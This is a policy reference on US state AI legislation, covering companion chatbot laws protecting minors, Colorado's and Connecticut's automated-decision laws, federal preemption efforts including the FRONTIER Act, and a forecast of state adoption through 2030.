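| What the company must try to prevent | Sexual images, and telling the teenager to engage in sexual conduct | The same, plus romantic talk, claims to be human and simulated emotional dependence | Romantic or sexual talk, encouraging self-harm or drug use, excessive praise, guilt about leaving, and secrecy from parents |
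| Tools for parents | None required | As appropriate to the risks for teenagers; always for children under 13 | Screen-time and account controls |
| Suicide protocol | Published, with yearly reports to the state | Required, but need not be published | Published, using evidence-based methods of detection |
| Who can sue | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general | Attorney general |

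The company can meet all three reminder rules by showing a permanent label and, every three hours, a notice that suggests a break. It can also follow Connecticut's longer list of forbidden behavior for teenage users everywhere, so practice could converge on both points.

The test for whether a company knows a user's age is harder to standardize. Suppose one of the teenagers gave a false birth date that made her 19, but keeps asking Robin for help with tenth-grade homework. California's rules for minors apply only if the company "knows" she is a minor, so it can probably treat her as an adult. Nebraska requires actual knowledge or "reasonable certainty", and it is debatable whether the homework provides that certainty. Connecticut also covers users the company has "reason to believe" are under 18. The homework should meet that test, although the company could answer that the birth date gave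 it reason to believe she was an adult.

Small changes to the product also change which laws apply. If the company moves Robin into a social media app, Nebraska's law probably no longer covers it, because the law exempts features of software that is not itself a chatbot. California and Connecticut have no such exemption. If the company instead removes Robin's personality and its memory of past conversations, Nebraska's law still applies, but California's and Connecticut's probably don't.

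New York and California have since gone further. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 bars chatbots in New York from flattering minors or suggesting that the chatbot has emotions, opinions or a real relationship with them, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A character like Robin would have to change completely for teenagers there. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that works without a government ID. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

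California's September law instead limits how long minors can chat and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess the risks to children and pass an independent audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that either New York's or California's law could be a model for other states in 2027. If some states follow New York and others California, chatbot laws will diverge again just as nearly every state adopts one.

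### Colorado's act and the bills like it

Colorado's act grew out of James Maroney's multistate working group of legislators. Members met regularly to hear from experts and companies and to agree on definitions, so that their states' laws would be compatible. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the act, took part, and his bill resembled the one Maroney was sponsoring in Connecticut. The group was deliberately attempting what reverse federalism later did for frontier laws, but without the backing of the largest companies.

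The act covered AI systems that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people based on traits such as race or age. They also had to run risk management programs and assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said he had reservations and asked legislators to revise it.

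The group's other bills did worse. Connecticut's broad bill failed in 2024. In 2025 it passed the state Senate again but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, saying the bill could hamper innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, arguing that it would burden smaller companies and discourage investment.

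In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who also took part in the group, began with a broad bill and replaced it with a much narrower one. The law, enacted in June 2025, bars companies from building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A lender whose software turns down more applicants of one race does not break the Texas law unless the state can show intent. Under Colorado's act, the lender would have had to look for the problem and try to prevent it.

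Colorado never enforced its own act. In an August 2025 special session, the legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, describes attempts to amend the act over two years and three sessions. The legislature passed a replacement on May 9, 2026, while lawsuits were pending and a court order blocked enforcement, and Polis signed it on May 14.

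DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk programs and the yearly assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences a decision about them, and explain and reconsider decisions that go against them. A large landlord that screens tenants with software would send notices and handle appeals instead of testing the software every year. EPIC said the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

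Connecticut moved in the same direction that month. Its 2026 statute requires employers to give written notice before software plays a substantial part in a decision about hiring, promotion or discipline. Under the statute, using software is no defense against a discrimination claim, and courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias. Employers therefore have some reason to test even though the law doesn't require it.

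Connecticut's definition also covers technology that employers use to "materially influence" a decision, the same phrase Colorado's replacement uses. So the two states that worked hardest on the original approach converged on a much weaker law.

### Why one kind of law spread

In the same session, Colorado and Connecticut each passed a chatbot law with detailed protections for minors but settled for requiring notice of automated decisions, so differences between states cannot explain the two outcomes. Four differences between the subjects could explain them: how visible the harm is, how many companies the law burdens, how strongly industry objects, and what the law costs the state.

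Visible harm to children greatly helped the chatbot laws pass. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) describes how parents of teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots told their stories to legislators. California's 2026 law is named after one such teenager, Adam Raine. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, seldom knows that software ranked her low, and discrimination usually shows up only in statistics on many applicants.

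But visible harm and sympathy for the victims were not enough to get every chatbot bill enacted. In October 2025, the month he signed California's first chatbot law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because its prohibitions were so broad that they might have kept children from using chatbots at all. New York enacted sweeping prohibitions a year later, so opinion may have shifted.

Chatbot laws also burden fewer companies. They mainly affect companies that offer chatbots to the public, while Colorado's 2024 act reached banks, employers, landlords and hospitals. Nebraska legislators deliberately kept the group small. Before the chatbot bill advanced, a committee added an exemption for customer-service bots, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). The Greater Omaha Chamber of Commerce, whose members might otherwise have had reason to worry, testified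 in favor of the bill.

However, Colorado's replacement law passed even though it still covers AI in consequential decisions generally, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out. It adds accommodations for insurers, lenders, hospitals and schools, which probably softened some opposition, but the main change was to reduce what each company must do. This suggests that a law covering thousands of companies can still pass if it requires little of each one.

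Industry opposition depends partly on how many companies a law covers and how much it requires of them, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause. Nobody testified against Nebraska's bill at its hearing, and Google testified for it. OpenAI supported California's second chatbot law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiations in Colorado, where many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

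But support from one large company isn't enough, as the fate of Workday's model bill suggests. Workday couldn't speak for the thousands of employers and lenders that a broad law would cover, whereas Google and OpenAI are among the main companies that chatbot laws regulate.

Company support also affects which laws pass. Safety advocates told Transformer that the laws Google favored would lock in weak protections, particularly because only attorneys general could enforce them. States can pass stronger versions, as California and Washington did by letting users sue, but Idaho and Nebraska did not.

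Cost to the state explains the least. The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* for Idaho's bill projected no additional spending. Colorado's 2024 act also relied on the attorney general for enforcement, so its direct cost to the state was probably modest too. Lamont and Youngkin objected to broad AI bills because they were worried about innovation and investment, not the state budget. A law that adds no spending may also get little enforcement. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a safety group, told Transformer that attorneys general in many states may lack the staff to enforce chatbot rules.

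Partisanship and federal policy probably also mattered. Discrimination is an old partisan dispute, the kind that split legislators in the cases Jacobson and colleagues studied. Party cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Polis and Lamont, who resisted broad rules, are Democrats. The White House also treated the two subjects differently, saying it would not target state laws that protect children.

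### Sexual deepfakes and AI therapy

Laws on sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual images of real people, spread even further than chatbot laws. Virginia extended its ban on sharing sexual images without consent to deepfakes in 2019. Few states followed at first, but after image generators became widely available, nearly every state passed a law on deepfakes of adults, children or both. The victims are easy to identify, and few legitimate businesses had reason to object because the laws mainly punish the people who make or share the images.

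AI therapy laws restrict chatbots that provide mental health care or claim to. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with separate AI therapy laws. Nevada, Utah and Illinois acted first, by August 2025, and Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed within about a year. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that Maine, for example, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including through AI. About 11% of the remaining 47 states therefore adopted a separate law in that year. This rate understates the spread, because Idaho, Nebraska and other states put a similar restriction in their chatbot laws.

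The table adds frontier laws, and rates each kind of law on the two factors that fit best. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Kind of law | Are individual victims easy to see? | Who has new duties | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Mainly people who make or share the images | Nearly all |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | Companies that offer chatbots to the public | 12 |
| AI therapy | Yes | Mainly providers of mental health chatbots | 8 |
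| Frontier models | Not yet | A few developers | 3 |
| Notice of automated decisions, 2026 statutes | Rarely | Many employers; in Colorado, also lenders, landlords and others | 2 |
| Duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Rarely | Many businesses of all kinds | 1, since replaced |

Frontier laws burden very few companies, and some of those companies support them, yet only three states have one. This suggests that whether a law spreads depends more on visible victims than on how many companies it burdens. But all three kinds of law with visible victims also burden few ordinary businesses, so the table does not fully separate the two factors.

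Colorado and Connecticut may soon provide a better test. During 2027, their notice laws will start requiring that people be told when software has influenced a decision about them. If rejected applicants then complain to legislators, as the parents of chatbot users did, the harm will be easier to see, but stricter rules would still burden just as many businesses.

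## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws through a federal statute, conditions on federal money, lawsuits and statements by federal agencies. Only a statute could displace laws in every state at once, and Congress has not passed one. The administration can use the other three without a new statute, but they are much weaker legally. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's account, they had not produced a ruling on the validity of any state AI law by late November 2026.

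| Route | Who can use it | What it does to a state law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Displaces every law the text covers | Usually needs 60 votes in the Senate |
| Condition on federal money | Congress, and agencies where Congress lets them set conditions | Leaves the law in force but costs the state money | The condition must be clear, related to the program and not coercive |
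| Lawsuit | The Justice Department or an affected company | Blocks all or part of the law, usually in one state | Needs a federal statute or constitutional right that the state law violates |
| Agency statement | Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Nothing directly | Has no force of law |

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority. The ban covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (Fortune, 2025). It exempted some laws, such as those meant to make AI easier to deploy, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*. It did not replace the state duties with federal ones.

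The Senate's rules require everything in a budget bill to concern taxes or spending. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to fit his proposal to override state AI laws to that requirement. His first version mentioned federal broadband grants but would have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the grants. The bill added only $500 million to the broadband program, but the think tank argued that the revised condition probably applied to the program's full $42.5 billion.

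Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she backed out. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed, so the margin is a poor guide to how many senators would accept another form of preemption.

If the ban had passed, it might have faced a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass a law. Congress can free companies from state rules, as it did when it deregulated the airlines in 1978. States could have argued that the ban was an order to legislatures because it had no federal policy behind it. Companies could have replied that it freed them from state rules, which was probably the better argument.

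Republicans tried again that November, looking for a way to attach similar language to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump called for "one Federal Standard". The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose the language, and Congress left it out of the bill. The ACLU has since said that Congress "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption, but the second proposal never came to a vote in Congress.

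### Conditions on federal money

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they have paid to build their networks. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked other agencies to look for ways to override those laws.

Congress can use conditions on federal money to get states to cooperate. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that kept a drinking age below 21. But in 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding for refusing to expand the program, because that left them no real choice. The leftover broadband money is a much smaller sum than Medicaid funding, so courts would probably uphold a condition that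 Congress attached to it.

The order's threat to withhold broadband money has a weaker legal basis because Congress created the program in 2021 without any condition about AI. The administration can cite its discretion over how states spend the remaining funds, but a state could answer that rules on hiring software have nothing to do with broadband. The threat also matters only to states that expect the money, and those states can choose to give it up and keep their AI laws.

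### Lawsuits

The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Unless Congress passes a new statute, it has to base those challenges on existing federal law or the Constitution.

The simplest argument for overriding a state AI law is that it conflicts with a federal statute. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But no federal statute sets general AI duties for developers, employers or landlords, so this argument doesn't work against most state AI laws.

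The administration could also argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states that a state may not discriminate against outside companies, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers objected that California's ban on selling meat from closely confined pigs in effect regulated farms in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and ruled that a law's effects in other states are not enough to make it invalid.

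A Texas developer that must publish a safety framework to do business in California is in much the same position as an Iowa pig farmer. The argument can still succeed, since six justices would let courts keep weighing a law's burdens against its benefits. It would be stronger against a rule that forced a developer to retrain a model for the whole country than against one that required an on-screen notice.

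Free speech challenges are probably the greater danger to state AI laws. The judge who applied Section 230 also struck down another of California's election deepfake laws under the First Amendment. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is software. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and other contentious content. A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion that the state cannot force it to give. California, New York and Illinois could reply that their frontier AI laws mainly require developers to describe their own procedures.

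The main test so far involved Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and the legislature replaced the act in May 2026 before a court decided whether it was valid. The administration got much of what it wanted. But the governor's doubts about the act and the act's first delay both came before the executive order, so the suits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

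### Agency statements

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI and state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, a law like Colorado's AI act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced the act by then. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

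EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot override state law by itself. An agency can override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it that power, but in a policy statement it only announces how it reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits over that label, and the Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight. In 2024, the Court also told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. A company could still cite the FTC's view in a lawsuit, and a cautious legislature might consider it.

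The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 has even less legal effect because it only makes recommendations to Congress, but it gave allies there a starting point for legislation. Blackburn released the first bill text for a federal framework, which also covers children's safety, platform liability and intellectual property, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

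### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a different proposal on June 4, 2026. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on the use or deployment of AI would have stayed in force.

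Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a guide from Trahan's office on which state laws the draft would displace. These laws include a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data and part of another California law on marking AI-made content. The guide said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish that from preemption.

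Opponents mainly objected that the draft reached too far. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current state minimum into a federal maximum. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on June 16 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft. In their letter, they argued that regulators' mistakes with social media showed the danger of "allowing Silicon Valley to write its own rulebook", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

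Some critics wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its broad preemption. Part of the problem was the unclear line between development and use. For example, Colorado's new law requires developers to supply documents to the companies that use their software. A court could have treated that requirement as a rule on development, which the bill would have blocked, or as part of a law on how employers and lenders use AI.

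On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the draft's provisions on frontier developers. Its limits on state law cover only three subjects but, unlike the draft's, have no expiry date. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

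The federal duties resemble those in the states, and some go further. Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also need continuing assessments by a federally licensed organization. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal disclosure and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

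### What Section 9 would displace

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects:

1. disclosure of information about catastrophic risks,
2. outside audits and verification related to those risks,
3. reports of safety incidents to government.

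The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the clause's targets.

The bill does not define "new," so it is uncertain whether it would displace the three existing state laws. If "new" means obligations created after Congress acts, the three laws would survive and only later ones would be preempted. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, California's duty to publish a framework might survive because it copies the federal duty, but any stricter state requirement would be preempted. A judge might accept the sponsors' summary as proof that they meant to displace all three laws, but many judges give the text more weight than statements about its purpose.

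The clause in Section 9 covers more companies than the federal duties do. The annual audit applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, while Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Its ban on state incident reporting rules covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", not only those involving frontier models. The rest of the clause mostly depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. So a state could perhaps still require a smaller developer to publish a risk assessment, but not to report the theft of its model.

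Some duties fall outside the three subjects. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because protecting employees who report dangers is not a disclosure by the developer. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from its original bill, might also survive. States could then pass the strictest kind of frontier rule, a ban on release, even though they couldn't pass the mildest, a disclosure requirement.

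Section 9 has no effective date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year after that to publish their frameworks. Unless courts read "new" narrowly, the state duties would lapse months before the federal ones began. The Commerce Department could later raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, so that the federal rules covered fewer companies, but only Congress could lower them.

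Four savings clauses protect state power over other matters:

1. generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers,
2. rules for companies and people who use or deploy AI, as long as they put no duties on how developers build, test or release models,
3. laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI systems,
4. rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

These clauses would leave most state AI laws alone, since deepfake bans, AI therapy laws and notices of automated decisions have little to do with catastrophic risk. The difficult cases involve companies that both build models and offer them to the public, as the largest chatbot companies do. For example, California requires chatbot companies to report to the state each year about users in crisis. For teenagers, the clause on minors should protect this rule. For adults, a company could argue that it is a developer and that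 these are reports of safety incidents. California would answer that the paragraph's heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the rule concerns how companies deploy a chatbot. California would probably win, but a company with a large legal budget might still take the question to court.

The bill would therefore impose a single rule on the subject where state laws already differ least. It would leave in place the different age checks in chatbot laws and the different definitions in hiring laws. It would help developers mainly by stopping more states from adding audits, as Illinois did, or setting their own reporting deadlines.

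Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. In a summary dated November 19, 2026, she called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill.

### One audit rule under three kinds of preemption

The Illinois audit duty shows why the choice between these versions matters. Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act's federal duties on July 1, 2027, and the only open question is how they affect state law. Assume courts read a ceiling as covering existing laws.

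Two companies have each trained a frontier model. Company A has $2 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $5 billion on AI in three years, so both the Illinois and federal audit rules cover it. Company B has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $400 million on AI in three years. Only the Illinois rule covers it, because its revenue is above that rule's $500 million threshold but its AI spending is below the federal threshold of $1 billion.

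| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Federal audit, due by July 2028; Illinois audit never starts | No audit |
| Floor | Illinois audit from January 2028, and federal audit due by July 2028 | Illinois audit from January 2028 |
| Three-year limit on state laws | Federal audit, due by July 2028; Illinois audit added in July 2030 | No audit until July 2030, then the Illinois audit |

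The difference would be small for Company A, since one auditor could probably do most of the work for both governments. Company B would face a yearly audit in one case and none in another.

A floor would also produce disputes about what "more protective" means. Illinois's act covers Company B and the federal bill does not, but the federal bill requires more of the largest developers. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. Illinois's act also yields to federal rules that require comparable audits, so the state would have to argue that a federal rule without an audit for Company B is not comparable.

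The three-year ban on state AI laws could become permanent. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, then renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. But companies could not count on that happening again, so a temporary ban on state AI laws would give them less certainty than the bill's text suggests.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress on January 3. Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, urged House leaders in September to act on AI immediately. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the House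 referred it to two committees the day it was introduced.

The main change would be that Democratic leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they are unlikely to bring up a ban on state laws that imposes no federal duties, like the 2025 moratorium. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would use the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan one. The party had not agreed on one by then, and a leading House Democrat had undercut the Obernolte–Trahan draft, as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported. There are now several to choose from. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework on catastrophic risk, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes. On the day Trahan called for a floor, Beyer and Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican,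 released an outline of a safety bill.

But Trump can veto any of these bills until January 2029, and most would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. The White House wants a single light standard. A federal floor that lets California and New York go further would be neither single nor light, and it would remove the industry's main reason to support a federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Any such standard would have to be a compromise, perhaps a ceiling that applies only to frontier safety and leaves states free to regulate everything else. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already comes close to that.

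The elections do not affect the administration's other tools. The task force can still sue states, and the FTC can adopt its statement. A Democratic Congress could use spending bills to restrict the task force and the FTC, but Trump would have to sign those too.

### What earlier technology laws did to the states

Congress has overridden state technology laws before. In 2003 more than 30 states had differing laws on junk email. California then passed a much stricter one, which would have barred advertisers from emailing people without their consent. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December, by 97 to 0 in the Senate and 392 to 5 in the House. It took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's ban was due to start, and allowed advertisers to email people until they asked them to stop.

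CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, bars states from setting stricter rules, except through laws against falsity or deception. It ended the dispute over consent, and companies have followed one rule on that point since. Litigation over the exception has continued. In 2025 Washington's supreme court held that the state's email law covers any false or misleading subject line, in a case about a retailer's claims that its sales were about to end. A savings clause like this one can therefore reopen differences between states two decades later.

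For health privacy, Congress set a floor that states can exceed. Federal rules on medical records, which grew out of a 1996 statute called HIPAA, leave any "more stringent" state rule in place. HIPAA generally gives a hospital 30 days to hand over a patient's records, but a 2011 Texas law gives providers with electronic records 15 business days, and that deadline still applies there. HIPAA raised protection in states that had little, but a national hospital chain must still check the law in every state. A floor for AI would probably work the same way, making states with weak rules more alike and leaving the strictest ones as different as before.

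The most common result has been no federal law. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a general privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it offered less protection than her state's law, and the bill never reached the House floor. A new bipartisan draft appeared in April 2024. That June, the committee canceled its vote on the draft minutes before the meeting, after Republican leaders objected.

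These cases suggest that Congress can easily set a ceiling on state laws when the laws are recent and the subject is minor and annoys both parties, but struggles when a large state has a strong law that its representatives want to keep. AI looks more like privacy, since California, New York and Illinois all have frontier laws, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act named those laws as their target. But the difference between parties may be smaller than in 2022, because the largest AI developers already support much of what the three states require.

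### Did the threats slow the states?

The federal privacy bills did not stop states from legislating, even though the states that acted knew Congress might override their laws. Five states had general privacy laws when the House committee voted in 2022, and 19 did by the end of 2024. Each year, about 14% of the states without such a law passed one. This does not prove that the threat of an override made states act faster, since privacy was popular anyway.

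The record on AI is mixed. Six months after the executive order, states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026). Illinois passed its frontier law and ten states passed chatbot laws after the order. But in Brennen's count, ten fewer states had a new AI law by July 2026 than by July 2025. Legislatures that meet only in odd years account for at most four of those ten. Shorter even-year sessions might explain some of the others, but the threats may also have had an effect.

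If federal pressure had an effect, it was probably on Republican-led states. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them held back. MultiState describes direct White House pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, and neither state is among the twelve with a companion chatbot law. Utah still passed a law requiring AI developers to embed data in their content so that people can tell whether AI made it. Four other Republican-led states passed chatbot laws, and the administration had said it would not target laws that protect children.

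The threats seem to have changed what new laws cover more than how many there are. Levy found that legislators had replaced broad bills with narrower ones, often about situations in which people may not know they are dealing with AI. Governors in both parties had been vetoing or weakening broad bills before the order, so the administration is only partly responsible for the shift.

None of this matches the rush in North Carolina, where local governments had three months to pass smoking rules before preemption took effect. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act offered states a similar grace period, but the word "new" in Section 9(b) might come to have the same effect. If legislators begin to believe that existing laws will survive, they will have a strong reason to pass their own before Congress acts. Most legislatures return in January 2027.

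## A forecast of state AI law to 2030

Ten states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. If states keep up that pace, about 35 will have one by the end of 2030. If adoption slows as it did for the insurance regulators' AI bulletin, the number will stall at about 15. The projections and probabilities that follow are this reference's own estimates.

### Step 1: Choose what to count

The main outcome is the number of states with a companion chatbot law, which Tobey and colleagues put at 12 in September 2026. A new bill counts if it becomes law by December 31 of the year in question and, like all twelve existing laws, requires both disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Laws that cover only therapy chatbots do not count.

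The second outcome is the number of states with a frontier law on California's pattern, of which there are three so far.

### Step 2: Find laws that spread before

California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2002. No other state followed until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals. About twenty states passed laws that year, and 46 had one by 2010. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018. From 2002 to 2010, an average of about 27% of the states without a law adopted one each year.

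State data breach notification laws never became uniform. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people and Texas gives them 60, while many states set no fixed number of days. States have also kept amending their laws since 2018, according to JD Supra's *Making a List and Checking it Twice*.

General consumer-privacy laws spread more slowly. California passed the first in 2018, and *US State Privacy Laws Overview* (Fazlioglu) lists two more in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. No state passed one in 2025. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont did in 2026, bringing the total to 23 (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*). Since 2018, an average of about 7% of the states without such a law have passed one each year.

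Most of these laws follow Virginia's pattern, which came from a bill that Washington State never passed. Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds that they have more in common than not. But they still differ in which companies must comply, as the thresholds for the four newest show in Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). A retailer might have 600 employees and hold, but not sell, ordinary purchase and browsing records on 30,000 people in each of the four states. Alabama's law would cover it because the threshold there is 25,000 consumers. Oklahoma's and Vermont's would not, because their thresholds are 100,000 and 35,000. Louisiana's would apply if the retailer's revenue exceeded $25 million.

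### Step 3: Project the pace forward

Ten of the 48 states without a chatbot law passed one in 2026, a rate of 20.8%. If that rate holds, about 8 of the remaining 38 states will pass one in 2027 and about 6 more will in 2028, bringing the total to about 20 states at the end of 2027 and 26 at the end of 2028.

The rate for the insurance bulletin fell from 37.5% in its first year to 11.4% in its second, about 30% of its starting level. If the chatbot rate falls by the same proportion every year, it will be 6.3% in 2027 and 1.9% in 2028, and only about three more states will ever pass a chatbot law.

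The forecast also needs a correction for legislative calendars. Four legislatures meet only in odd years and held no regular session in 2026, so only 44 states had a normal chance to act, and the rate among them was 22.7%. The corrected forecast applies that rate to every state in odd years and to all but those four in even years. The correction makes little difference because the higher rate roughly offsets the missed sessions.

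| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of breach notice laws, 27% a year | 22 | 30 | 39 |
| 2026 rate continues, 21% a year | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| 2026 rate, corrected for legislative calendars | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Pace of privacy laws, 7% a year | 15 | 17 | 22 |
| Rate falls as the insurance bulletin's did | 14 | 15 | 15 |

### Step 4: Adjust for party, reach and company support

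In 2026, six of the 17 states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had no chatbot law passed one (35%), compared with four of the 27 states that voted for Donald Trump and held a regular session (15%). If these rates continue, about 33 states will have a law by the end of 2030, including 17 of the 19 Harris states and 16 of the 31 Trump states. That is only about two fewer than a single overall rate would give, but the party gap matters a good deal to teenagers in states like Texas and Florida, which are less likely to pass a law.

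Bills that nearly passed also suggest that 2027 could be a busy year. By August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, chatbot bills had passed at least one chamber in Arizona, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Utah without becoming law. Maine and Utah already had narrower laws from 2025, and Arizona's Democratic governor vetoed her state's bill. Five of the seven states voted for Trump in 2024. At the constant rate, eight new states would act in 2027, one more than if all seven of these did.

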